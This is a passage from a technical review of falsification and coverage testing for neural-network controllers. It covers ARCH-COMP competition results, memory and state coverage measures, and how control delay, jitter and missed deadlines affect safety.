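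Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a large language model as the optimiser. After every simulation, the model receives the robustness, the output signals and the moment that determined the robustness, and proposes the next input. It also receives the names of the signals, so it can predict that full throttle and no brake will make a car exceed a speed limit. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, needed the fewest simulations on average for 14 of 21 competition requirements. For six of them, its first simulation typically violated the requirement.

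A language model can use the output signals to choose its next test. For example, one gearbox requirement is that the car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 s. Full throttle at the first three of the seven control points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 in that period. The output signal shows that the speed was still rising at 20 s, which suggests applying full throttle for longer, but the robustness value of 0.4 doesn't show this. Full throttle at all seven points gives 120.2, which violates the requirement. However, the benchmarks have been public for years, so the language model may have encountered them in training.

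### The competition results on neural controllers

The yearly ARCH-COMP competition gives all tools the same models and requirements. In 2025, each tool had ten attempts per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). Two of the models, the magnet and the steam condenser, have neural network controllers, and the steam condenser's network is recurrent.

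The table gives the results of four tools and random search when participants could choose the shape of the input signals. Each entry is the number of successful attempts out of ten, with the average number of simulations in those attempts in brackets. A dash means there was no result.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | FReaK | PSY-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet, recovery | 10 (39) | 4 (50) | 10 (322) | 10 (2) | 10 (367) |
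| Magnet, recovery with wider tolerance | – | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 0 |
| Magnet, settling at the start | – | 0 | 0 | 10 (192) | 0 |
| Steam condenser | – | 0 | 0 | 10 (45) | 0 |

FReaK was the only one of these tools to violate all four requirements. ARIsTEO also uses a surrogate, but a simpler type of model. On the first requirement, random search needed far fewer simulations than ATheNA and PSY-TaLiRo, two tools that minimise robustness or a score based on it. But when the rules prescribed three constant segments, random search needed 277 simulations on average, compared with 76 for PSY-TaLiRo and 58 for ATheNA. An optimiser's advantage over random search thus depends heavily on the shape of the signals.

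The averages leave out failed attempts, which makes tools that often fail look better than they are. On the first requirement, ARIsTEO averaged 50 simulations and ATheNA 322, but if ARIsTEO's six failures each used the full 1,500 simulations, it ran about 2,300 for every violation it found. The success rates are also uncertain because each tool had only ten attempts. A tool that succeeded in all ten could have a true success rate as low as 74%, and one that failed in all ten could have a rate as high as 26%.

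The condenser is another case where a negative result depends on the search. Part-X, another method in the PSY-TaLiRo toolbox, estimates what share of the possible inputs violates a requirement. For the condenser with freely chosen signals, both the lower and upper limits of its estimate were zero at 95% confidence, yet FReaK found a violation in all ten attempts. The results are compatible because the Part-X estimate applies only to signals that the chosen control points can produce, but an engineer who saw only that estimate could wrongly conclude that violations were absent or extremely rare.

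FReaK did not take part in 2026, which helps to explain why no tool violated the condenser requirement that year. Two new tools, CRLFal and GLLMPro, joined. Khandait and colleagues describe CRLFal as a reinforcement learning agent that builds the input signal step by step. At each step it receives a reward based on how much the latest behaviour contributes to a violation, instead of receiving a single robustness value at the end of the run. CRLFal had a budget of 100 simulations.

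FalsifAI competed in neither year. Three of its developers took part in 2025 with ForeSee, which addresses the scale problem and doesn't use neuron outputs. The competition therefore provides no evidence on whether neuron coverage helps.

### Which comparisons are fair

The methods need different levels of access, and the usual measures of cost leave out different parts of the work.

| Method | Access beyond the system's inputs and outputs | Usual measure | What the measure leaves out |
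|---|---|---|---|
| Breach, S-TaLiRo | None | Simulations or time | Little |
| FalsifAI | Every neuron's output | Successes out of 30 | Cost of each success |
| Synthify | The network's inputs and outputs | Trials or time | Little in the time, which includes fitting the proxy |
| FalConN | None | Experiments on the real system | Training and solving |
| FlexiFal with a neural surrogate | None | Search time | Training in advance |
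| LLM-Falsifier | Names of the signals | Simulations | Running the language model |

The ten-minute comparison between Synthify and PSY-TaLiRo is one of the fairest. Both tools ran on the same server, in the same programming language and with the same annealing algorithm, and the ten minutes included the time spent fitting the proxy. Shi and colleagues left out Breach and several other tools because they were written for other programming environments, and they say that methods that look inside the controller rest on different assumptions. Their results show that Synthify outperforms one good conventional tool, but they don't show whether it outperforms FalsifAI.

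Comparing methods by the number of simulations is fair when simulations take up most of the running time. Saving 30 simulations of a model that takes an hour to run easily makes up for a few minutes of training, but for a cruise control model that runs in a second, training can take longer than the simulations it saves. The competition's running times can't be compared directly because the participants used their own machines.

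Some tools also require manual work that is easy to overlook. According to the report for 2025 by Khandait and colleagues, ATheNA's team wrote a scoring function by hand for every requirement after studying how the model works. The function for the condenser rewarded large swings in the steam flow during the last 5.5 s. FlexiFal's team chose the number of initial simulations by trial and error.

An experiment to measure what neuron coverage contributes has to vary only the rule for keeping a signal, comparing neuron coverage, input-space coverage and random choice. The signal shapes, descent method, simulation budget and number of starting points should stay the same. Fal_Inp is the closest existing comparison, and random choice would show whether either kind of coverage is worth computing. The magnet would be a suitable first test because its network is public and the competition has already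 published results for random search.

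## Coverage measures for recurrent networks, learned policies, signals and states

The eight neuron criteria need a log of every neuron's output, which a supplier may refuse to provide. They also don't measure memory inside the network. When either is a problem, a tester can instead count states of the network's memory, combinations of situation and action, features of signals, or the states and outputs of the plant. Each needs a different kind of access and misses a different part of the behaviour over time.

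### Memory inside the controller

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one execution to the next. With s for the hidden state and the other symbols as before, the two kinds of controller are:

feedforward: cₜ = N(uₜ, yₜ)

recurrent: (cₜ, sₜ₊₁) = R(uₜ, yₜ, sₜ)

The past affects a feedforward controller only through the plant, so two runs that reach the same gap and speeds continue identically if the lead car behaves the same way in both. With a recurrent controller, the runs can diverge if the hidden states differ, so the tester has to cover combinations of plant state and hidden state.

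One way to apply neuron coverage to a recurrent network is to unroll it, making one copy per step and treating the copies as successive layers. A run of 500 executions then requires 500 copies. Du, Xie and colleagues (2019) object in *DeepStellar* that a layer of the unrolled network often has no fixed role across inputs of different lengths, so they measure coverage of the hidden state instead.

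Their method runs the training data through the trained network and records the hidden state at every step. Principal component analysis then reduces each hidden state to its values along the k directions in which the states vary most. The method divides each direction into m equal intervals, which gives mᵏ boxes. Each box that the training data visit is an abstract state, and each move from one box to the next, including staying in the same box, is an abstract transition. For a digit classifier with 128 numbers in its hidden state, three directions and ten intervals gave 632 abstract states out of 1,000 boxes, and 6,186 abstract transitions.

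### An example with three states

Imagine a recurrent cruise controller whose memory reduces to one number that rises while the car is braking. Three intervals give the abstract states low, medium and high. Suppose the training data contain these transitions:

| From | To low | To medium | To high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| High | 0 | 2 | 8 |

A test run goes through the states low, low, medium, high, high. It visits all three states, so basic state coverage is 100%. It uses four of the seven transitions in the training data, so basic transition coverage is 57%. The missing transitions are medium to medium, medium to low and high to medium. The run has tested how the memory builds up but not how it fades. A second run through low, medium, medium, low raises transition coverage to six out of seven, or 86%.

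Two further criteria give more weight to states and transitions that are common in training. By default, a transition's weight is its probability given its starting state. The first run covers transitions with weights of 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, which add up to 2 out of a total of 3, or 67%. The fifth criterion, boundary coverage, counts boxes that were never visited in training but lie within n steps of boxes that were.

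The formulas have two gaps that matter for a controller. None of the five measures counts a direct jump from low to high that never happened in training, because transition coverage counts only transitions from training and boundary coverage counts only new boxes. A tester would want to know about such a jump. The measures also ignore how long the controller stays in a state, so two consecutive executions in the high state produce the transition from high to high, and fifty add nothing more.

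### How well the memory criteria found errors

Du and colleagues evaluated the criteria on two speech recognisers and two classifiers that read a handwritten digit one row of pixels at a time. In one experiment, they started with 100 recordings and added either 1,100 slightly altered ones or 1,100 adversarial ones, which attack software had altered to make the recogniser produce a chosen wrong transcript.

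| Boxes | Measure | With altered recordings | With adversarial recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 directions, 10 intervals | States | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| 3 directions, 10 intervals | Transitions | 37.9% | 44.0% |
| 6 directions, 10 intervals | States | 26.0% | 35.4% |
| 6 directions, 10 intervals | Transitions | 3.4% | 6.4% |

Transition coverage separated the two groups at both settings, while state coverage separated them only with the finer boxes. Finer boxes don't always help, though. When Du and colleagues doubled the number of intervals in the six-direction setting, transition coverage was 0.4% for both groups.

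They also used coverage to choose which images to alter next. In six hours of testing on one digit classifier, guidance by state coverage produced 69,777 misclassified images, guidance by transition coverage produced 35,228, and random testing produced 19,738. An older tool that uses neuron coverage on the unrolled network produced 244. State guidance found about twice as many errors as transition guidance, even though it reached only 43% transition coverage, compared with 94%. *RNN-Test* (2019) likewise reports that guidance by its own state coverage works better than guidance by neuron coverage.

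A more recent tool, *DeepCover* (2024), extracts much smaller models, with 25 to 100 states for networks whose hidden state has 64 numbers. That makes full coverage more realistic and lets a tester inspect each state, but a large state in the model can group hidden-state values that lead to different control actions.

### Change in one step and patterns over several

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *testRNN*, measure an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, without building an abstract model. At each step, an LSTM has a memory and a list of outputs h. The tool adds up the positive outputs to get ξ⁺ and the negative ones to get ξ⁻, and then computes how much the two sums have changed since the previous step:

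Δξₜ = |ξ⁺ₜ − ξ⁺ₜ₋₁| + |ξ⁻ₜ − ξ⁻ₜ₋₁|

If the outputs go from (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) to (0.1, −0.6, 0.3), ξ⁺ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and ξ⁻ from −0.2 to −0.6, so Δξ is 0.8. A test covers a step if Δξ exceeds a threshold at that step. Coverage is the share of steps that at least one test covers. A digit with 28 rows has 28 steps to cover. Because ξ⁺ and ξ⁻ are sums, Δξ can miss changes that cancel out. For example, if two outputs go from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.5), Δξ is 0.

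A similar measure uses the LSTM's forget gate, which controls how much memory is kept at each step. For longer patterns, the tool divides the values of ξ⁺ or ξ⁻ into two or three levels, gives each level a letter, and counts how many of the possible letter sequences the tests produce. Two letters give 64 possible sequences over six steps but about 10¹⁵ over 50, so the tester has to choose a short range. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) lists a "stepwise" measure of change in one step and a "temporal" measure. These appear to be the one-step and sequence measures under later names.

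All these items are tied to fixed step numbers. That makes sense for an image of a digit, where the fourth row is always near the top. In a control run, the 300th execution has no fixed meaning, because the same braking manoeuvre can begin a second earlier or later. A tester could adapt the sequence measure to a controller by counting patterns in a window that slides along the run, as the timed neuron criteria do.

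A second difference is what the tester can change. Huang and colleagues alter images directly, and Du and colleagues alter recordings directly, but someone testing a controller can change only the external signal and the starting state. Good results on digits and speech therefore don't establish that the same criteria find faults in a recurrent controller. The competition's steam condenser, which has a recurrent network and known violations, would be suitable for testing whether they do.

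### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores what happens after each action. The trained controller is called a policy, and one run is an episode. If the policy is a feedforward network, the eight neuron criteria apply unchanged.

The simplest way to track a policy is cumulative neuron coverage, which is instant neuron coverage over all the episodes so far. This figure invites a misleading comparison with the reward. Consider four imaginary episodes from the training of a policy with 100 neurons:

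| Episode | Reward | Coverage in this episode | Cumulative coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 30 | 60% | 76% |
| 3 | 60 | 50% | 78% |
| 4 | 90 | 40% | 79% |

The correlation between reward and cumulative coverage is 0.89, but cumulative coverage can never fall and reward tends to rise as the policy learns, so the two would correlate even if they were unrelated. The correlation between reward and per-episode coverage is close to −1, which is also plausible because a skilled policy may keep the car in a narrow range of situations while a poor one swings between extremes. Training also changes the weights after each update, so the cumulative figure combines neurons from different versions of the network. Freezing the policy before measuring coverage avoids this.

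Other measures for policies count states and actions, so they don't require access to the neurons. The tester divides the states and the actions into bins. State coverage is the share of state bins that the tests reach, action coverage is the share of action bins, and state-action coverage is the share of state-action pairs. Suppose the cruise controller's gap can be too short, about right or too long, and the controller can brake, hold or accelerate. A run in which the car brakes when the gap is too short, holds when it is about right and accelerates when it is too long gives 100% state coverage and 100% action coverage, but only 33% state-action coverage, because it covers three of the nine pairs.

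The other six pairs include accelerating when the gap is too short. A good policy should rarely, if ever, do that, so low state-action coverage may reflect a good policy rather than too few tests. The list of pairs is more useful than the percentage because the tester can check it for dangerous pairs. None of these counts include rewards. A larger suite usually has both higher coverage and more failures, so a tester has to compare suites with the same number of episodes to find out whether higher coverage goes with more failures.

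Pairs don't record duration. If the policy has memory, the bins must also include its hidden state, or two different situations will look the same.

### Features of signals inside the model

Engineers often build a cyber-physical system in Simulink, MathWorks' modelling program, as a diagram of blocks connected by lines that carry signals. Counting which lines the tests use is of little value. Bartocci, Mariani and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal Feature Coverage and Testing for CPS Dataflow Models* that a single random test covered every signal of an automatic gearbox. They propose measuring how varied the signals are instead, which requires access to the model's internal signals but not to the neurons.

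The method computes ten features, each a single number, for each signal in each run: the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, the peak, the highest instantaneous frequency, and five measures of the shape of the signal or of the distribution of its values. It then divides each feature's range into N equal bins. The feature's coverage is the largest N for which the test suite fills at least 95% of the bins. If N is less than 20, every bin must be filled.

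For example, the mean of the cruise controller's acceleration command can lie between −3 and 2 m/s². Five runs with means of −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 fill five bins of width 1, so the coverage is 5. Five runs with means between −0.4 and 0.4 have a coverage of only 1, because if the range were split into two bins, all five would fall in the upper one. The coverage of the whole suite is the average over all features and signals. This average has no upper limit, so unlike a score of 100%, it doesn't imply that testing is complete.

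The ten features describe a signal over a whole run, but only the highest instantaneous frequency depends on the order of the samples. A run in which the car brakes too weakly for 5 s and then too strongly for 5 s can therefore have the same values for the other nine features as a run in which these errors alternate. A tester who cares about order could compute the features over shorter windows or add features such as the longest time the signal stays above a limit.

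Bartocci and colleagues tested the method with ten STL requirements on five Simulink models: a fuel controller, the gearbox, an aircraft elevator system, and the competition's magnet and steam condenser, which have neural controllers. They inserted one fault at a time to create 219 faulty versions. A test detected a fault if the original model satisfied the requirement and the faulty one violated it. Test suites that maximised feature coverage detected about 26% more faults on average than the best of the other methods. In their best runs, these suites detected every fault in most of the models after about five hours.

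The other methods included three falsification set-ups, Simulink's own test generator, and adaptive random testing, which spreads the inputs out. Bartocci and colleagues omitted plain random testing because adaptive random testing usually does better. Ten faults, all in the aircraft model, were wrong comparisons, such as "less than" in place of "greater than". Feature coverage detected all ten, and the other methods detected none of them.

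The comparison puts falsification at a disadvantage. The other methods produced one suite on the original model and ran it on every faulty version, while the falsification tools had to search each faulty version separately and divide their time budget among the versions. If that budget was the 20,000 seconds of the final comparison, each of the 78 faulty aircraft models got about four minutes. Bartocci and colleagues say that a full assessment of falsification needs more work.

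The choice of faults is a more serious limitation for neural controllers. The seven fault types add noise or an offset to a signal, reverse its sign, or swap an operation in a block. None of them represents a network that has learned the wrong response in some region, so the results are better evidence about wiring mistakes than about training errors.

The method also has a version that targets a particular requirement by keeping only features whose correlation with robustness is above 0.5 in absolute value. Finding these features took about four minutes per requirement, but this version detected about as many faults as the one that covered all features.

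### States of the plant

State-space coverage measures how much of the plant's range of behaviour the tests have reached. One method is to divide the range into boxes and count the visited ones. *Coverage Explorer* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) uses a smoother score. It gives each visited state a bell curve with an area of 1, and the score is the area under the upper outline of all the curves. In the paper's example, states at 20 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 score about 2. Adding a state at 25 raises the score to 2.595 instead of 3, because its curve overlaps the one at 20.

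These figures match curves with a standard deviation of 3. With a standard deviation of 1, the state at 25 would add 0.99 instead of 0.595, so testers need to choose this width as carefully as the threshold of a neuron criterion. The score never falls when the tests visit more states. But it doesn't depend on the order of the states, and a car that passes through a dangerous state gets the same score as one that stays there.

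To raise the score, the tool picks a target in a poorly covered area and steers the system towards it, using a linear model fitted to earlier runs. One benchmark is the neural collision-avoidance controller for aircraft. The controller normally advises the pilot to do nothing, so most flights test little of its behaviour. Sheikhi and Bak steered the other aircraft to varied positions so that the controller would have to advise turns. The average score over ten rounds was about 5,500, compared with 2,300 for random inputs and 64 for the Python version of S-TaLiRo. They measured only coverage, not how many faults the tests found. S-TaLiRo searches for violations and does not try to visit varied states, so its low score is a poor measure of how well it finds faults.

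### Regions that no run can reach

Boxes and targets are not useful in parts of the state space that the plant can't reach. Suppose a system's output y starts at 0 and changes by at most 1 per second, and a tester wants to cover all values from −10 to 10 at all times from 0 to 30 s. At time t, the output can't be farther than t from 0, so one sixth of this area is unreachable. A perfect test suite would cover 83%, and one in six randomly chosen targets would waste simulations. If the tester widens the range to between −30 and 30, half the area is unreachable.

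The limit is easy to calculate for this system, but usually not for a car with a neural controller, because the controller keeps the car out of many states. Coverage of 60% may then mean that the tests were poor or that the controller is good. The uncovered states may also include those that the requirement forbids.

Sheikhi and Bak reduce the waste by choosing targets just outside the regions that earlier runs have visited, within the overall range of the data. Their score has no denominator, so unreachable states don't lower it, but the tester can't tell how much remains to be covered. FalsifAI's variant Fal_Inp uses coverage of the input space, which has no unreachable regions because the tester can apply any allowed input. But different inputs can still lead to nearly identical runs.

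### Outputs as values and as whole signals

A tester who can observe only the system's outputs can use them in place of the plant's state. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, show why covering every output value isn't enough. They use the system above, with the requirement that if y ever exceeds 6 within 30 s, it must never be below −6 in that time. One run that climbs to 10 and another that falls to −10 cover both extremes, but neither violates the requirement, because a violation needs y to go above 6 and below −6 in the same run.

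An older method from robotics, the rapidly exploring random tree, extends earlier runs towards values it hasn't reached yet. Once it has covered the upper and lower halves separately, little in the method favours a run that crosses from one to the other. It found no violation of this requirement in ten attempts, while Ernst and Fejlek's method found one in all ten. Their method draws one, two or three random targets, each consisting of a value and a time, picks the earlier run that comes closest to all of them, and alters that run's input. With two or three targets, it can aim for combinations such as "high early and low late". It draws targets from slightly beyond the range it has observed at each time, which limits the effort spent on unreachable values.

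They compared several ways of exploring, each with ten attempts at each of 74 requirements for three systems. None of the systems had a neural controller. Their method found a violation in 703 of the 740 attempts, compared with 307 for uniform random inputs. But a random generator that favours extreme values and simple signal shapes found one in 685 attempts without using the outputs. Such a generator is therefore worth trying before building a search around output coverage.

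The choice of output also affects the success rate. For the gearbox, exploring by vehicle speed with single targets succeeded in 376 of 400 attempts, and exploring by gear in 339. Adding outputs or targets helps only up to a point. With five or more dimensions, the success rate dropped noticeably because the same number of simulations had to cover a much larger space.

### Matching the measure to the controller

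| Controller | Available access | Suitable measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Every neuron's output | Timed and differential neuron criteria | How much the neuron affects the plant |
| Recurrent | Hidden state and training data | Abstract state and transition coverage | Duration, and jumps absent from training |
| LSTM | Outputs and gates at each step | One-step and sequence coverage | The same pattern at a different time |
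| Learned policy | States and actions | State-action coverage | Order and duration |
| Any, in a block diagram | Internal signals | Signal feature coverage | Mostly order within a run |
| Any | Plant state | State-space coverage | Order, duration and the controller's memory |
| Any | Outputs only | Output coverage with several targets | Behaviour between the targets |
| Any | Inputs only | Input-space coverage | Whether different inputs cause different behaviour |

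## Testing for delay and missed deadlines

The eight coverage criteria measure how neuron activity unfolds over consecutive executions, but not whether each control action reaches the plant on time. Simulations often treat the network as instantaneous, so the model reads the sensors, computes the action and applies it at the same simulated moment. A real controller needs time for each of these steps. If the simulation omits this delay, tests cannot reveal the faults that the delay causes, whatever input signals they use.

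Coverage can go up when actions arrive late. Late actions tend to make the plant swing around its target, and the network's inputs swing with it. More neurons' outputs then rise and fall by the required amount, so positive and negative differential coverage increase while the system becomes less safe.

### How delay makes a loop unstable

In the simplest case, y is the deviation from a target, and the controller pushes y back at a rate of K times the deviation τ seconds ago:

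dy/dt = −K · y(t − τ)

Without delay, y shrinks smoothly to 0. With a delay, the controller keeps pushing after y has passed 0, because it is acting on an old measurement. If the delay is long enough, each overshoot is larger than the one before.

The limit is the delay at which the swings neither grow nor shrink. Suppose y = cos(ωt). Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), and the right-hand side of the equation is −K cos(ωt − ωτ). A cosine delayed by a quarter of a cycle is a sine, so the two sides match when ωτ = π/2 and ω = K. The loop is therefore stable only if Kτ is below π/2. With K = 5 per second, the limit is about 0.31 s. Overshoot begins when Kτ exceeds 1/e, at a much shorter delay of about 0.07 s, so a stable loop can still violate a requirement that forbids overshoot.

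The value π/2 applies only to this plant. For a neural network, the counterpart to K is how steeply the action changes with the input, which varies between situations. A network may therefore tolerate a delay of 0.2 s in steady driving but not during hard braking.

### Where the delay comes from

Computation is often a small part of the delay. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot whose policy executes ten times a second. The cameras take about 30 ms to deliver an image, and processing and the network take 5 ms each, for a total of about 40 ms. The robot coped with this delay, but its performance fell substantially when the researchers raised the network's time to 60 ms. If the other delays stayed the same, the total was then about 95 ms, still within the 100 ms control period. Finishing before the next execution therefore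 does not show that a controller is fast enough.

Sampling adds delay even if the computation takes no time. The plant keeps receiving the same action until the next one arrives, so with a control period T, the action is based on a measurement that is T/2 old on average. Some systems also delay actions deliberately. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, describe a scheme called logical execution time, in which every action takes effect at the start of the next period. This makes the delay predictable but raises the average age of the measurement to 1.5 T.

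In the example with K = 5 and a control period of 0.1 s, the loop is stable if actions take effect two periods late and unstable if they take effect three periods late. Three periods are 0.30 s, just below the limit of 0.31 s, but holding each action adds 0.05 s on average, which brings the total delay above the limit.

### How late a signal could be

Time robustness measures how far a signal could shift in time before the verdict changes, whereas ordinary robustness measures how much the signal's value could change. Eberhart and Sprunger, in *Hybrid System Falsification and Reinforcement Learning*, credit time robustness to Donzé and Maler (2010). For an atomic condition, the backward-looking version is how long the condition has been true or, if it is false, minus how long it has been false. The forward-looking version uses how long the condition will stay true or false. The backward-looking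 version is the relevant one for delays, because a delayed signal has at each moment the value it would otherwise have had earlier.

Suppose a car that is too close to the one ahead must restore the gap within 5 s. As before, m is the gap minus the limit. In two imaginary runs, m starts below zero, rises at 5 m/s as it crosses zero, and levels off at 1 m.

| Run | m reaches zero at | Robustness | Time robustness against lateness |
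|---|---|---|---|
| Early recovery | 2.0 s | 1 m | 3.0 s |
| Late recovery | 4.8 s | 1 m | 0.2 s |

Both runs have an ordinary robustness of 1 m, because m reaches that value before the deadline in each. If both signals arrive 0.3 s later, the early run's robustness is still 1 m, but the late run's drops to −0.5 m, so the late run violates the requirement.

Signals can also shift separately. *Temporal Robustness of Stochastic Signals* (2022) gives an example in which two signals must stay close to each other during a fixed interval. They can shift by 12 time steps if they move together, but by only 3 if they move independently. The smaller number applies to a late controller, because the delay shifts the ego car's response but not the lead car's motion.

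Time robustness helps find runs with little time to spare, but it doesn't measure how much delay the controller tolerates. The tester computes it by shifting a finished signal in time, whereas a delay inside the loop changes the signal's shape, as the growing swings in the simple example show. To measure the tolerated delay, the tester has to simulate the system with the delay in the loop.

### Measuring execution times

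Yusuf and Gaaloul suggest that the extra complexity of learned controllers may slow their responses, but they infer this from counts of blocks and connections. A tester should measure response time on the hardware that will run the controller. The cruise control network needs only about 1,700 multiplications per execution, which should take well under a millisecond on most processors. Late actions are more likely to come from its sensors, communication or other programs on the same processor.

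The measurement should separate these causes of delay. *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?* (2026) distinguishes the time the policy takes on a small robot computer from the round-trip time from sending a request to receiving the actions. The difference is the communication and service overhead. The paper also examines the 99th percentile and the maximum, because averages hide rare delays.

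Xu and colleagues explain that execution times on modern processors often have a long tail, which makes the true maximum difficult to find. A delay that occurs once in 100 executions has about a 60% chance of not appearing in 50 measurements, yet a controller that executes ten times a second would encounter it every 10 s on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing a delay that occurs once in 1,000 executions, the tester needs about 3,000 measurements. Both probabilities assume that delays are independent, but delays can come in bursts, so the log should record their order.

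*Physical AI* (2026) lists what must fit before the deadline: the longest computation (including input and output), the longest wait for other programs, and the greatest variation in when the task starts. A full assessment also includes sensor, communication and actuator delays.

### Injecting delay and jitter

With these measurements, the tester can add timing faults to the simulation. The plant must keep moving while the network computes, and each action must take effect only after its delay. *VLALagBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, converts latency into control steps, so 100 ms at 20 steps per second becomes two steps. Control steps are too coarse for short delays, since a delay of 0.04 s would round to zero with a control period of 0.1 s. It is better to count simulator steps. If each lasts 0.01 s, the same delay is four steps.

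VLALagBench also extends each task's deadline by the steps the robot spends waiting, so the robot can still take the same number of actions. This makes sense for measuring how well the policy acts, but a tester checking an STL requirement should leave its deadlines unchanged. For example, the car must restore the gap within 5 s however long its controller takes.

The tests can proceed as follows:

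1. Run the suite without delay. Violations at this stage are not timing faults.
2. Add a constant delay to every action and increase it until a run violates the requirement.
3. Draw a different delay for each execution from the measured times, which adds jitter, or variation from one execution to the next.
4. Let some executions miss their deadlines, in the patterns that the design permits.

The first step also shows whether the controller is good enough for the other three steps to be informative. *CORE-RL* (2026) evaluated policies on a simulated car task with delays of 0, 1, 2 and 5 steps, using 10,000 episodes per configuration and a failure limit of 5%. One policy failed in 19.5% of episodes with no delay. Testing it under delay can show that it gets worse, but it already exceeds the limit without delay.

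Replaying a list of recorded delays does not fully test the software. *Do Inference Optimisations Survive the Closed Loop?* acknowledges that its own replay leaves out queues, overlapping computations and the consequences of a missed deadline.

### Missed deadlines

When an action isn't ready in time, the system needs a rule for what the plant receives and another for what happens to the unfinished computation. *A Controller Synthesis Framework for Weakly-Hard Control Systems* (Seidel, Maggio and Allgöwer, 2026) lists the usual choices. The plant can receive the previous action again (Hold) or zero (Zero). The software can abandon the computation and start a new one (Kill), let it finish and skip the next execution (Skip), or let it finish and then immediately start the next one (Queue).

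The simulation has to handle missed deadlines by the same rules as the real software. Suppose every computation takes 0.13 s and the control period is 0.1 s. Under Kill, no computation finishes, so the plant never receives a new action. Under Skip, it receives one every 0.2 s. Seidel and colleagues point out that much of the theory assumes Kill, although common operating systems don't provide it and typical controllers behave more like Skip. The choice between Hold and Zero also matters. If the controller misses a deadline while a car is braking, Zero releases the brakes and Hold keeps them on.

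Designers often specify that a controller may miss at most m deadlines in any n consecutive executions. Engineers call this a weakly-hard constraint. Xu and colleagues instead give the number of deadlines the controller must meet, so their "6 in 10" permits the same patterns as "at most 4 misses in 10".

Such a limit doesn't distinguish between scattered misses and bursts. In the example with K = 5 and a period of 0.1 s, but with instant computation and Hold, the controller responds to a deviation of 1 m by moving it towards zero at 5 m/s. If the next execution is on time, the deviation is 0.5 m when the new action arrives. If one execution misses its deadline, the same action lasts 0.2 s and brings the deviation exactly to zero. If four in a row miss, it lasts 0.5 s and the deviation ends up at 1.5 m on the other side of zero. Both patterns satisfy "at most 4 misses in 10". A designer can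 rule out the second by also limiting consecutive misses.

There are 386 ways to place at most four misses in ten executions, so a tester can try every pattern for one critical second of a run, but not every permitted pattern over a run of 500 executions. Xu and colleagues note that a miss in a steady state may matter far less than one during a manoeuvre that needs large, rapid corrections, so these manoeuvres are the best place to start. They measure the effect of misses as the distance between the actual trajectory and the ideal one. A tester can do the same by running each input signal with and without the misses and recording the largest difference between the two trajectories.

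### Neural controllers under delay

In *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026) tested a neural driving policy on a simulated motorway. They trained it with no delay between observation and action, then added delays of up to 0.5 s, during which the traffic kept moving. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if both kept the same speed and course. The table gives its 10th percentile, the value that one reading in ten fell below.

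| Average delay | Lane departure, constant delay | Lane departure, random delay | Time to collision, constant delay | Time to collision, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 0.01% | 0.6% | 25.0 s | 17.6 s |
| 0.15 s | 3.3% | 3.5% | 20.7 s | 15.4 s |
| 0.20 s | 23.2% | 11.5% | 16.9 s | 14.5 s |
| 0.25 s | 24.4% | 19.2% | 16.5 s | 13.4 s |
| 0.30 s | 54.2% | 28.5% | 11.7 s | 12.7 s |

Without delay, the probability of lane departure was 0.01% and the time to collision was 28.0 s. The policy acted about once a second, so even a delay of 0.3 s fit well within the period. As with the robot, checking for missed deadlines would have revealed no problem.

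Random delays did more harm than constant ones when the average delay was low. At 0.1 s, a constant delay had no effect on lane departures, but random delays made them about sixty times as likely. Random delays with a low average still include some long ones, which the policy handles poorly. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, which Su and colleagues used later in their analysis, 14% of them exceed 0.2 s when the average is 0.1 s. A test with a constant delay equal to the measured average can therefore miss the problem. At higher averages, constant delays do more harm than random ones, because some of the random delays are short enough to be harmless.

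The results also depend on which requirement is tested. The median headway, the time gap to the vehicle in front, was 4.8 s without delay and 4.7 s with a constant delay of 0.3 s. With that delay, the car left its lane more than half the time, which a tester who checked only the median headway would have missed.

Su and colleagues then added a switch that hands control to simple rule-based controllers when the policy is late. At an average random delay of 0.3 s, their best-balanced version raised the time to collision from 12.7 to 37.7 s, but also raised lane departures from 28.5% to 35.7%. At 0.1 s, it slightly reduced the time to collision and raised lane departures from 0.6% to 4.1%, so fallback controllers need the same delay tests as the network. Su and colleagues tested only one policy in one simulator, and they expect delay to do less harm in slower environments or with policies that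 can adapt to it.

The effect also appears outside driving. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of learned policies under disturbances that included late observations, late actions and a varying control period, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. On a simulated one-legged hopping robot, latency cut the policies' scores by about two-thirds, because a late action makes the robot fall over. On a simulated humanoid, the two highest-scoring policies survived only about a quarter of the episodes under action delay. In the wider comparison, the method that coped best with late actions had trained its policies on varied physical conditions, although it was designed to handle changes in the plant rather than delay.

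*Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) gives conditions that mathematically guarantee a system with a neural controller returns to its target from nearby states, however long the delay is. The simple loop at the start of this section can't have such a guarantee, because for every positive K some delay makes it unstable. For the guarantee to hold, the plant would need to settle by itself at a rate faster than K.

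### Coverage of timing faults

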